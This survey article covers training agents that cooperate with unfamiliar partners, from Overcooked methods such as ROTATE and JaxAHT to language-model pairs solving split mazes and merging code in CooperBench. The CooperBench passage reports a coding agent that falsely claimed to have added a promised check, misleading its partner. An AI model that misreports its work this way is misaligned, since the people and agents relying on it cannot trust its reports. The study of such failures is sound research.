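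The plate is now an unreliable signal. It may be untouched because a stranger was playing earlier, even though the cook's current partner is a teammate and the two will earn points for every soup. A cook that sabotages the game whenever the plate hasn't moved would lose those points. It can still lower its score with other teams by using a strategy that doesn't fit theirs, such as circling in the opposite direction.

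Sarkar and colleagues used these teams to train a single agent and tested it with people in Overcooked. It scored significantly higher than self-play agents and agents trained with partners that merely acted differently, and participants rated it significantly better too. Its scores with people were above human level.

### ROTATE: finding the agent's weak points

The methods so far create all the partners before the final agent starts to learn, so the choice of partners can't take its weaknesses into account. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) alternates between creating partners and training the agent. It trains a new partner that exposes a weakness in the current agent, adds that partner to a growing pool, trains the agent with the whole pool, and repeats.

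A partner with which the agent scores nothing is easy to make, since it only has to stand in the way. To find partners from which the agent can learn something, Wang and colleagues use cooperative regret:

$$\text{CR}(\pi^{\text{ego}},\pi,s)=V(s\mid\pi,\text{BR}(\pi))-V(s\mid\pi,\pi^{\text{ego}})$$

Here *V* is the expected team score from situation *s* onward, π is the partner's policy, BR(π) is the best response to it, and π^ego is the agent's policy. Regret is the number of points the team loses because the agent isn't the ideal teammate for this partner. The overall objective is

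$$\min_{\pi^{\text{ego}}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\text{CR}(\pi^{\text{ego}},\pi,s_0)\right]$$

where *s*₀ is the start of the game and π ranges over partners that can reach a minimum score with somebody. The agent tries to make its largest regret with any such partner as small as possible.

Regret from the start of the game excludes hopeless partners but not saboteurs. Suppose three partners have these scores:

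| Partner | With its best response | With the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks the pot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooks well but only circles anticlockwise | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Blocks the pot unless it sees a handshake | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The anticlockwise cook would teach the agent something useful, but the saboteur has the highest regret. ROTATE therefore also measures regret from situations in the middle of a game, including those the agent and the partner reached together. It adds a bonus for the score that the best response could still achieve from there. Once the saboteur has permanently blocked the pot, no teammate can score, so both the regret and the bonus are zero from that point. With the anticlockwise cook, a better teammate could take over at almost any moment and do well.

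Wang and colleagues tested this in a small game in which either player can end play, which leaves both worse off. When they trained partners to maximise regret from the start only, the last partner was almost certain to end the game in more than a third of the possible situations. The last partner trained with ROTATE's objective almost never did.

They then compared ROTATE with six other methods on the five Overcooked layouts and a foraging game. Each agent played with 9 to 13 new partners per task, some trained by self-play or BRDiv and some written by hand. ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can do well alone, a method that trains with the least helpful partners came first. Of the six other methods, CoMeDi was the strongest overall, while Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with self-play partners, which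 resemble those it trains with. *JaxAHT* (2026), which gives every method the same amount of computing, finds that no method is consistently best.

A larger bonus for competence made the training partners easier to work with and raised the agent's score in training, but agents trained with a medium bonus did best with new partners. ROTATE also matched or outperformed the other methods with stand-ins for human players.

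### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

All these methods assume that strangers fail to work together because they have different ways of cooperating. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *OvercookedV2*, that most failures in the original kitchens happen simply because a new partner leads the agent into situations that it never met in training and can't handle. For example, when people left plates on several counters, some of Carroll and colleagues' agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

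Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a variation on the cat and dog game. Alice sees the pet and presses any of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, odd-numbered for one animal and even-numbered for the other. Bob can identify the pet from the bulb's number whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need a convention. But in self-play Alice settles on one button, and Bob learns only its two bulbs. He then fails with a new Alice who presses another button. A Bob trained with a random Alice got a perfect score with everyone.

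To test this explanation in Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten with additional starting situations:

1. Pair the agents with each other and record their games, without letting them learn.
2. Save every tenth situation.
3. Train each agent with its own copy, starting each game from one of the saved situations.
4. Repeat these steps ten times during training.

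| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, added situations | Cross-play, added situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The added situations more than doubled the cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, although no agent had trained with a stranger. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Fictitious Co-Play's results also fit this explanation, because unskilled partners leave objects in odd places and stand in the way, which exposes the agent to many unusual situations.

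But unfamiliar situations do not explain everything. In Coordination Ring, where cooks can clash by circling in opposite directions, cross-play scores were still 71 points below self-play scores, the largest remaining gap. The saved situations also came from games between the ten agents, so each agent had some indirect exposure to the others' habits.

Carroll and colleagues had foreseen this objection in 2019 and thought it unlikely to be right, partly because of an experiment with a planning program. The program calculated a new move at every step, so no situation was unfamiliar to it, yet it also did much worse with the human stand-in than with its own copy. They noticed that the program overestimated its partner, expecting it to move as efficiently as the program itself did, while human play was much slower. This is a different problem from a clash of conventions or an unfamiliar situation.

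The first two rows of the table also show a weakness of cross-play as a test. Self-play agents from separate runs cooked well together in Cramped Room, but in 2019 people did better there with agents trained on human play than with self-play agents. Agents from separate runs may share blind spots that only playing with a person would reveal.

### A kitchen where cooks have to communicate

Gessler and colleagues redesigned the game so that covering more situations would not be enough. In OvercookedV2, a cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The recipe varies, and in the new layouts only one cook can see the sign that shows it. The other has to find out what to cook, and the team can lose points for a wrong soup. There are three groups of layouts:

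- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner but costs points. Self-play teams avoid the cost by inventing a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks can see whether a delivery was correct. They have to work out a code during the game.
- In Demo Cook, the informed cook can show what to make by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

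The table gives average scores in self-play and cross-play on the simple version of each layout. It includes other-play, which here shuffles the ingredients.

| Training method | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol Formation | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Added situations | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
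| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Adding situations no longer solves the problem, except to some extent in Demo Cook, where the informed cook's actions have an obvious meaning. On the first two layouts, the methods that do best in self-play do worst in cross-play, and the rank correlation is −0.8 on both. On Demo Cook it is 0.4. (These values are calculated here and cover only four methods.)

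Fictitious Co-Play had the highest cross-play scores on the first two layouts, but these were far below what a self-play team can score. Gessler and colleagues used a relatively small population of partners and think a larger one might help. Whatever the population's size, a fixed strategy cannot work well in Test-Time Protocol Formation, because the cooks have to agree on a code while they play.

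*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* used OvercookedV2 to test two methods meant to let agents learn from the current games without further training. Both choose actions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The training partners came from methods such as Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv and CoMeDi, and the test partners followed hand-written rules. The agents often scored below random baselines, both with new partners and in new kitchens, and did not improve as they played more games with the same partner. They may have scored below random partly because a random agent rarely finishes a soup, so it is seldom penalised for a wrong one.

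### Practising in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training a single agent on arbitrary layouts, hoping this would force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent trains only with a copy of itself, but the kitchen keeps changing. A program takes the walls from one of the five original layouts and places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, while making sure the cooks can still make soup. The program can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens.

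A smaller game shows why this might help with new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must go to different green squares. On a fixed grid, self-play agents learn rules such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which fail with a partner that learned the reverse. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play learns to respond to its partner, but only on that grid. If the squares and starting positions change in every game, "red goes up" is useless, and the agents need a rule that depends on where they both are.

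Jha and colleagues left the original grid out of their agents' training, then tested the agents on it with new partners. The agents scored 0.931 on a scale where a perfectly adaptive player would get 0.955. They did significantly better than self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents, even though those had trained on that grid. They also did better on 100 new grids.

In Overcooked, all methods trained for three billion steps. People scored higher with the self-play agent trained in many kitchens than with population-trained agents, and rated it as more cooperative than any other agent in the study. So self-play can produce a good partner for strangers if the task varies enough. However, these kitchens are fully visible. If a recipe were hidden, varying the layout would not by itself stop two cooks from inventing a code for it.

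Choosing which kitchen layouts agents train on may also help. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) uses 6,000 generated layouts for training and tests agents on five new ones with a stand-in for a human player. Selecting training layouts by the team's score worked better there than selecting them by regret, although ROTATE successfully uses regret to create partners.

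## A 2026 comparison of training methods on equal computing budgets

Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and ROTATE all did well in the papers that introduced them, but each research group chose its own test partners, amount of training and settings. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Google released *JaxAHT*, a software library and a study that compares ten training methods under controlled conditions.

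### Why earlier comparisons were unreliable

A new method may beat Fictitious Co-Play in the paper that introduces it because it is better, or because the test partners happen to resemble the ones it trained with. Its developers may also have tuned it for weeks but run Fictitious Co-Play with settings from someone else's experiment, such as the learning rate, which controls how much an agent changes after each batch of games. The JaxAHT researchers found that the same method could do well or badly in Cramped Room depending on such settings.

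Trying many settings for every method used to take too much computing time. With older software, one run of LIAM, a method that models teammates, took 40 minutes for only 3 million steps (a step is one move in the game). The new library trains many agents at once on a single graphics processor and finished 300 such runs in about two hours. The researchers estimate that the older software would have needed about 200 hours to do them one after another.

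### How the study worked

The study used Cramped Room and Coordination Ring from Overcooked, Hanabi with three colours and three numbers instead of five of each, and a foraging game in which two agents collect food on a 7×7 or 12×12 grid. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents next to a piece can pick it up if their levels add up to at least its level. Full-size Hanabi would have needed too much computing, because ordinary self-play alone typically takes about a billion steps.

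The ten methods fall into three classes, and every method in a class got the same number of training steps:

| Class | Methods | Steps in millions (Coordination Ring) |
|---|---|---|
| Train an agent with partners that already exist | PPO, LIAM, MeLIBA | 30 (60) |
| Create a set of partners, then train an agent with them | Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv, LBRDiv, CoMeDi | 195 (390) |
| Create partners and train the agent in one process | TrajeDi, COLE, ROTATE | 195 (390) |

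For each method and task, the researchers then did the following:

1. They tried 140 combinations of settings, or all of them if there were fewer. Fictitious Co-Play had only 90.
2. They kept the combination that did best with a group of validation partners. None of these partners appeared in training or in the final test, so nobody could tune a method to the test itself.
3. They trained the method five times with these settings and different random starting values, for longer than during tuning.
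4. They tested the resulting agents with new partners.

Some of the test partners were hand-written programs. One forager collects food in a fixed order, and another chooses two squares beside a piece of food and waits for its teammate to stand on one of them. One cook only carries onions, and another only handles plates and deliveries. The Hanabi programs include SmartBot, which had failed completely with self-play agents in an earlier study.

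Other test partners came from self-play, BRDiv, LBRDiv (a later version of BRDiv) and CoMeDi. The Overcooked tests also included programs that imitated human players. For foraging, the researchers had 180 people play with various programs and used their games to train a human-like partner. They first removed people who often stood still, attempted many impossible moves or repeatedly scored nothing, so the partner may be more competent than an ordinary beginner. The Hanabi tests had no partner based on human play.

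This design may favor Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi, because the trained test partners came from the same methods that these four use to create their training partners. The individual test partners were new, but their styles may have been familiar to agents trained this way. TrajeDi, COLE and ROTATE did not have this possible advantage.

### Scoring an agent against the best known partner

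A low team score can mean that the agent cooperates badly or that its teammate is weak. To separate the two, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, proposed dividing the team's score by the score of a best response to the same teammate. JaxAHT averages this ratio over all *n* test partners:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(\pi,\pi_i)}{J(\text{BR}(\pi_i),\pi_i)}$$

Here *J* is the average team score, π is the agent, πᵢ is a test partner and BR(πᵢ) is the best response to that partner. Researchers rarely know the true best response, so they use the best partner they have found instead.

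Suppose two agents each cook with a strong and a weak teammate:

| Teammate | Best known partner | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cook | 200 | 160 | 130 |
| Weak cook | 40 | 10 | 36 |
| Average score | | 85 | 83 |
| Average ratio | | 0.525 | 0.775 |

X has a slightly higher average score. But with the weak cook, X gets only a quarter of the possible points, while Y gets 90%. The average hardly shows this because games with the weak cook involve so few points. Using the share of possible points instead gives both teammates equal weight, which makes sense for measuring how well an agent fits in with different partners. X is still the better choice for someone who only wants as many soups as possible.

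Cooperative regret, which ROTATE uses, is the difference between the same two scores. The soccer method for removing the effect of skill also uses subtraction, but it corrects for the player's own ability. The ratio corrects only for the teammate's ability, so a more skilled agent still tends to score higher than a less skilled one with equally good teamwork.

An average ratio of 1 may be impossible. The ROTATE paper by Wang and colleagues gives an example in which two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. One teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An agent that doesn't know which teammate it has will average 0.5 over the two, whatever it does.

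The ZSC-Eval researchers also wanted more varied test partners. They trained candidates with extra rewards for particular events in the game, then selected a group whose best responses differed as much as possible. To check the result, they ranked five training methods by how well their agents did with people and compared this ranking with those from three kinds of artificial partner. The rank correlations were:

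| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitators of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first of the five methods with self-play partners but fourth with people, so the choice of test partners can reverse a result. The ranking with ZSC-Eval's own partners was close to the ranking with people, but with only five methods, a random ordering would reach a rank correlation of 0.90 or more about 4 times in 100.

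Wang and colleagues also found that the kitchens Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages hardly distinguished the methods, since even self-play agents did well there with new partners, so JaxAHT left both out. But in a short attacking drill in simulated football, self-play agents reached only 0.20 of the best known score with new teammates, while the six other methods reached 0.66 to 0.81. Self-play agents may therefore not fit into a new team even in a game that rewards running and shooting.

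### No method won on every task

ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest methods overall in *JaxAHT*, and each came first on at least one task. COLE, which concentrates its training on the partners it cooperates with worst, was often the weakest. It did best with self-play test partners, probably because the partners it creates resemble them.

Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi, an older method that encourages partners to produce varied sequences of actions, did better than the researchers expected. Several later methods were designed to overcome the weaknesses of these two. The researchers suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled the amount of training less strictly.

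However, unequal training can't easily explain ROTATE's earlier success. ROTATE came first on five of six tasks in its own paper, where Wang and colleagues also tuned all the methods and gave them equal numbers of steps. JaxAHT used different test partners, added Hanabi and left out three of the five kitchens, so ROTATE's lead probably depended partly on the tasks and partners. ROTATE's more modest result in JaxAHT is easier to believe because Caroline Wang, who led the work on ROTATE, is also the contact author for JaxAHT.

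The methods that first create a fixed set of partners did notably worse on the larger foraging grid than on the smaller one. The other two classes did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that creating all the partners in advance works less well in larger environments. But the agents in the first class also trained with partners from Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi, so the drop may be mainly due to BRDiv and LBRDiv.

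### Does it help to model teammates?

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method with no special way of representing teammates. LIAM and MeLIBA add one. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced LIAM. In LIAM, an encoder uses only what the agent itself has seen and done to produce a description of the teammate, *z*ₜ, which the policy takes as input. A second network, the decoder, is needed only during training, when it uses *z*ₜ to reconstruct what the teammate currently sees and does.

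The encoder and decoder learn by minimising

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[(\hat{o}_t-o_t)^2-\log P(a_t\mid z_t)\right]$$

where *H* is the number of steps in the game, *o*ₜ is the teammate's observation, *ô*ₜ is its reconstruction and *a*ₜ is the teammate's action. The loss is small when the numbers contain enough information to tell what the teammate is doing. MeLIBA also learns a description of the teammate, using a form of training meant to help it adapt to new ones.

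In *JaxAHT*, the effect of modelling depended on the game:

| Task | Result compared with PPO |
|---|---|
| Foraging, both grids | About the same |
| Reduced-size Hanabi | LIAM and MeLIBA clearly worse |
| Cramped Room | LIAM and MeLIBA better |
| Coordination Ring | MeLIBA better |

MeLIBA was substantially better than PPO and LIAM in the two kitchens. It is less clear whether this advantage depends on the training partners, because the study's text reports it with partners from both Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, but a figure caption limits the benefit of modelling to CoMeDi's more varied partners.

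The foraging result differs from that of Papoudakis and colleagues, who found in 2020 that LIAM generally improved scores in three environments, including a foraging game. Their agent could see only four cells in each direction on a 20×20 grid, so it often had to infer what a distant teammate was doing. It also played with the same ten teammate policies it had trained with.

The JaxAHT researchers propose that modelling helps in Overcooked because the cooks need complementary roles. If one carries onions, the other should deliver soup, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. This is a hypothesis, because the study did not vary the need for roles while keeping the rest of a game the same.

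The general idea has support in theory. In Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, information about a partner matters only if it changes the best response. Their example is a game in which player X chooses A or B and player Y chooses C, D or E:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

X needs to know whether Y will choose D, but doesn't need to tell C from E because A is the best response to both. Similarly, an agent doesn't need a detailed model of a teammate if the same behaviour suits every teammate it is likely to meet.

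Hanabi doesn't fit this explanation well. The best response there depends heavily on how the partner uses hints, so modelling should help, but it clearly hurt performance. The researchers suggest that a network with memory may already learn enough about its teammates without a separate model, and that the extra task of modelling them can interfere with learning to score. All the agents in this part of the study, including PPO, had such a memory.

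Their evidence that memory can be enough comes from *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025). Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained agents with ordinary memory networks to cook with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could tell its partner which job to do. As a game went on, the researchers could read the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory more and more accurately, although training had not required the agent to store it. When a fast preparer turned into a fast server halfway through a game, the agent learned to give it the other job.

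The memory contained much less of this information when the agent could not influence its partner's job, which supports the idea that agents learn about partners when it is useful. But Mon-Williams and colleagues ran their experiment in Overcooked, the one game where JaxAHT found an added benefit from explicit modelling. Their result therefore shows that memory can hold a model of a partner, but it does not explain why a separate model helps in Overcooked and hurts in Hanabi.

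### When an agent beats the best known partner

The JaxAHT researchers usually estimated the best possible score with each test partner by training a specialist, a PPO agent that played only with that partner for 10 million steps. They then tried every specialist with every test partner and used the highest score for each partner. For some hand-written foragers, they could program an ideal teammate, so they knew the best possible score exactly.

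Even so, some agents in the main comparison did better than the best specialist without having met the partner in training. The researchers think this is because a specialist starts from nothing and may rarely get a reward with a difficult partner, while an agent that has practised with many partners already knows how to play. The difference in training time may also matter, since the other agents trained for at least 30 million steps. Training the specialists for as long would help separate these explanations.

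The researchers raised the reference score whenever an agent beat it. This keeps every ratio at or below 1, but it also means that an agent's score depends on which other agents took part. Suppose agents P and Q play with two test partners, and both reference scores are 100:

| | P with first partner | P with second partner | Q with first partner | Q with second partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 90 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
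| Original ratio | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Ratio if a new agent scores 150 with the first partner | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

P leads at first, 0.70 to 0.675. After the change, Q leads 0.575 to 0.55, although neither has played another game. Ratios from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same partners and reference scores.

The problem also affects training methods such as BRDiv and ROTATE, which estimate best responses while they create partners. If ROTATE underestimates what a good teammate could achieve with a partner, it also underestimates the agent's regret and may overlook a useful training partner. In the ROTATE paper, Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with separately trained best responses and found some error but no consistent bias. This comparison would not reveal the problem if the separately trained responses also fell short.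 The JaxAHT researchers suggest starting from an agent that already cooperates well, instead of training each best response from scratch.

### Trying to learn about a partner during play

Even an agent that has practised with many partners may need to learn more when it meets a new one. The transformers in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), largely failed to do this in OvercookedV2. The researchers trained them with two main methods:

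- Algorithm distillation, in which a transformer studies recordings of agents learning to cook with a partner, from their first clumsy games to their last good ones. It learns to predict each next action, in the hope that it will improve with a new partner in the same way.
- The decision-pretrained transformer, which receives a sample of earlier moves and learns to predict what a fully trained agent would do next.

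The recordings came from agents learning to cook with 80 trained partners. The four types of test partner were hand-written. One focused on finding out the recipe and added little on its own, one kept to its own part of the kitchen, one did a fixed job, and one always chose the most useful next action. The agents cooked with them in six familiar kitchens and two new ones. In one new kitchen, only the cook on the right could see the recipe. In the other, the pot and the serving counter had swapped places.

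The average scores were:

| Kitchens | Algorithm distillation | Decision-pretrained transformer | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six familiar | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Two new | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Both methods scored at least slightly better than random play in five of the six familiar kitchens, but the averages obscure much worse results in the sixth. The cooks there often get in each other's way, and the two methods scored −7.9 and −15.9, while random play scored 0.

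These are raw scores, and some partners contributed much more than others. In four of the familiar kitchens, agents trained by either method scored 40 with the partner that chooses the most useful action, but random play also scored 35 to 40. In the same kitchens, agents trained by either method scored 0 with the two least helpful partner types. Without a reference score, readers cannot tell how much a better teammate could have achieved.

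The agents' average scores were about the same in their last 20 games with a partner as in their first 20, which is the clearest evidence against adaptation. Larger networks, records of up to 10,000 steps and a training objective aimed directly at the score all failed to produce clear improvement during play. Showing the agents their partner's actions raised the average score for algorithm distillation from 8.1 to 9.0 in familiar kitchens but lowered it from 2.6 to −0.5 in new ones.

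The hand-written partners were not the only cause of the poor results. The agents scored somewhat better with new partners trained by reinforcement learning, but still improved little from game to game.

A lack of improvement means little when the partner can earn 40 points almost alone. But in the crowded kitchen, the agents could easily have done better. Random play scored 0 there with every type of partner, and an agent that stopped trying to cook would probably have scored about the same, but neither method learned to do this.

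## Language-model agents paired with other models

Unlike the agents in Hanabi and Overcooked, agents built on language models can explain in ordinary words what they see and intend, and ask when something is unclear. Models from different developers have also learned from much of the same text, so two strangers may already share many habits of communication. But their developers trained them separately and did not agree on how they would work together. Some companies have published standard formats for messages between agents, though no one can make every developer use them.

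*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 models could cooperate, without any agreed format, on a maze that a model could also solve alone.

### Half a map each

The maze is a six-by-six grid drawn in text symbols, with walls in about 30% of the cells. The shortest route takes seven to nine steps on average. Each of two agents gets a map with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents move through the maze together, and both must agree on each step. They can write whatever they like, except that they must use a code word when they reach the goal. A game lasts at most 50 turns.

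Free conversation is hard to grade automatically. Davidson and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, read each transcript and extract the agreed moves. A program then checked the route under many ways of numbering the cells and kept the most favourable reading. The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{a-b}{a}$$

where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents walk into a wall two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. A pair that ends up farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

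Other grading models mostly agreed with GPT-4.1, but the program missed some unusual answers. GPT-5 sometimes wrote cells as "r1c2", which the program didn't recognise, so it counted correct solutions as failures.

The researchers compared four conditions:

- One model sees the whole map.
- One model sees both half-maps and has to combine them.
- Two copies of a model see half a map each.
- Two different models see half a map each.

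The second condition separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with someone else. The comparison is imperfect because models working alone could review their answer before submitting it. Pairs could discuss every step but had no separate review.

### Alone, with a copy and with another model

With the whole map, most models scored above 0.5 and half came close to solving every maze. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Nearly all of them then dropped significantly when they had to work with a copy. The table shows some of the results with copies:

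| Model | Average score with a copy | Mazes solved with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 tests described below use newer ones, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

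A model's success at solving mazes alone did not reliably predict its success with a partner. Both o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could solve the mazes alone, but two copies of GPT-4.1 mini almost never reached the goal together. Performance seemed to drop most for distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Most of these models are also small, so their size may explain the drop instead. Grok 3 mini is small too, but its developer reportedly built it without distillation, and two copies of it did much better together than two copies of the larger Grok 3.

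Playing well with a copy, by contrast, predicted success with a different model very well. Davidson and colleagues published scores for 33 mixed pairs, drawn from 18 models. These pairs averaged 0.61, and the average of their members' scores with copies was 0.60. Across the 33 pairs, the two figures have an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.95. Mixing developers made little difference. The 12 pairs with models from two companies averaged 0.57, and their members' scores with copies averaged 0.58. (All these averages and the correlation are calculated here from the published scores, counting both speaking orders equally.)

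This is very different from Hanabi, where separately trained agents often scored almost nothing together. Two copies of a language model have not practised the maze together, so they have no private code for it. Like strangers, they have to tell each other what is on their maps and how they number the cells. A test with copies therefore measures much of the same ability as a test with strangers. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* found something similar with language models in Hanabi, where mixed teams of two models scored between what each model scored with copies of itself.

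The prediction fails for some models. Davidson and colleagues tested four from different developers in every combination:

| Model | With a copy | Speaking first with the other three | Speaking second with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Claude Sonnet 4 did worst when paired with a copy of itself, but its pairs with Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than GPT-4.1's pairs with the same models, whether it spoke first or second. Two copies of Sonnet sometimes got stuck confirming the same move, and a different partner could apparently break the loop. Testing a model with a copy of itself can therefore underrate it if its bad habits only cause trouble when both players have them.

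### How the pairs fail

In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave coordinates as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in both systems, so nothing seemed wrong at first. But the cell that one agent called (1,2) was (2,1) to the other. The first agent also said that a cell it couldn't see was open, when its partner's map showed a wall there.

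When GPT-4.1 was paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini misread its own map and reported an open cell at (3,2). GPT-4.1 shared its map, but Gemini wrongly corrected it, and GPT-4.1 accepted the correction, suggesting only that they be careful. Some drop-in soccer teams made their robots ignore teammates' messages to avoid this kind of mistake, but an agent with only half the map needs its partner's messages. In a similar dispute with Gemini, Grok 3 mini noticed the confusion, compared the two maps again and asked Gemini to confirm, and Gemini then accepted the right move.

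Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 misunderstood the game. The first announced that it was moving down, without waiting for agreement. The second thought this move applied only to its partner and went right, as if the two could explore separately. The instructions did not explicitly forbid this, and the grading program did not account for it, so part of Sonnet's low score when paired with copies of itself comes from an ambiguity in the test.

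Successful pairs usually began by agreeing on a description of the maze. Davidson and colleagues scored each pairing on how often its agents confirmed the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them. Across 53 pairings, counting each speaking order separately, the correlation between this score and the result was 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead also tended to do better, but planning seemed to help only when the agents had first exchanged enough information. Stronger models may simply do all of these things more often, which could explain the correlations.

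The instructions told every agent that the game was timed and that it should hurry, which may have discouraged some from starting with a long explanation.

### Letting the stronger model speak first

The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The largest difference was for Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 0.74 when Grok 3 mini spoke first and 0.42 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In 25 of the 33 mixed pairs, the score was higher when the model that did better with a copy of itself spoke first. It was lower in six pairs and the same in two, and the average advantage was 0.07 (calculated here).

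The first messages help explain this. In one example, o3's first message defined a coordinate system, gave the agents' positions, requested the missing cells and proposed a next step. GPT-4.1 mini's first message explained the map symbols but not how it would refer to cells. When o3 spoke second in another game, it partly copied the weaker model's style and planned only one step at a time.

Davidson and colleagues therefore propose "relay inference", in which a strong model starts the conversation and a cheaper one takes over. They tried this with o3 and two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results. At that point o3 had seen only half the map, so it could not have revealed the route. They also tried the reverse, starting with two weak models and later replacing one with o3. The later o3 joined, the less it helped.

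Someone deploying an agent can apply this remedy easily, but it works only if that agent gets to speak first. If two companies both follow the advice, one of their agents must still go second. The result is also weak evidence about tasks in which the important misunderstandings arise later.

### Coding agents in one code base

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks in which two language-model agents each add a feature to the same software. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can message each other. A program then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

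In January 2026, pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time on tasks that required writing two features. A single agent writing both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages reduced conflicting edits for most models but did not significantly improve success. Khatua and colleagues distinguish between agreeing on where to edit and agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use. The merged program had no conflicting edits but still failed.

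In other cases the agents had the information and didn't use it. One agent announced exactly where it would insert a piece of code, and its partner carried on as if that code would not exist. Another promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported falsely that it had. Its partner, which could not see the other copy of the code, relied on the report. When Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand, they attributed 42% to agents that ignored what a partner had clearly told them, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

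Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied agents that may not know they have a teammate. Peter Stone, who helped name ad hoc teamwork in 2010, is a co-author. For example, one developer might ask an agent to make a list ignore capital letters when sorting, while another asks a second agent to add descending order. The agents may both rewrite the same line. Each version works on its own, but the merged program satisfies only one developer.

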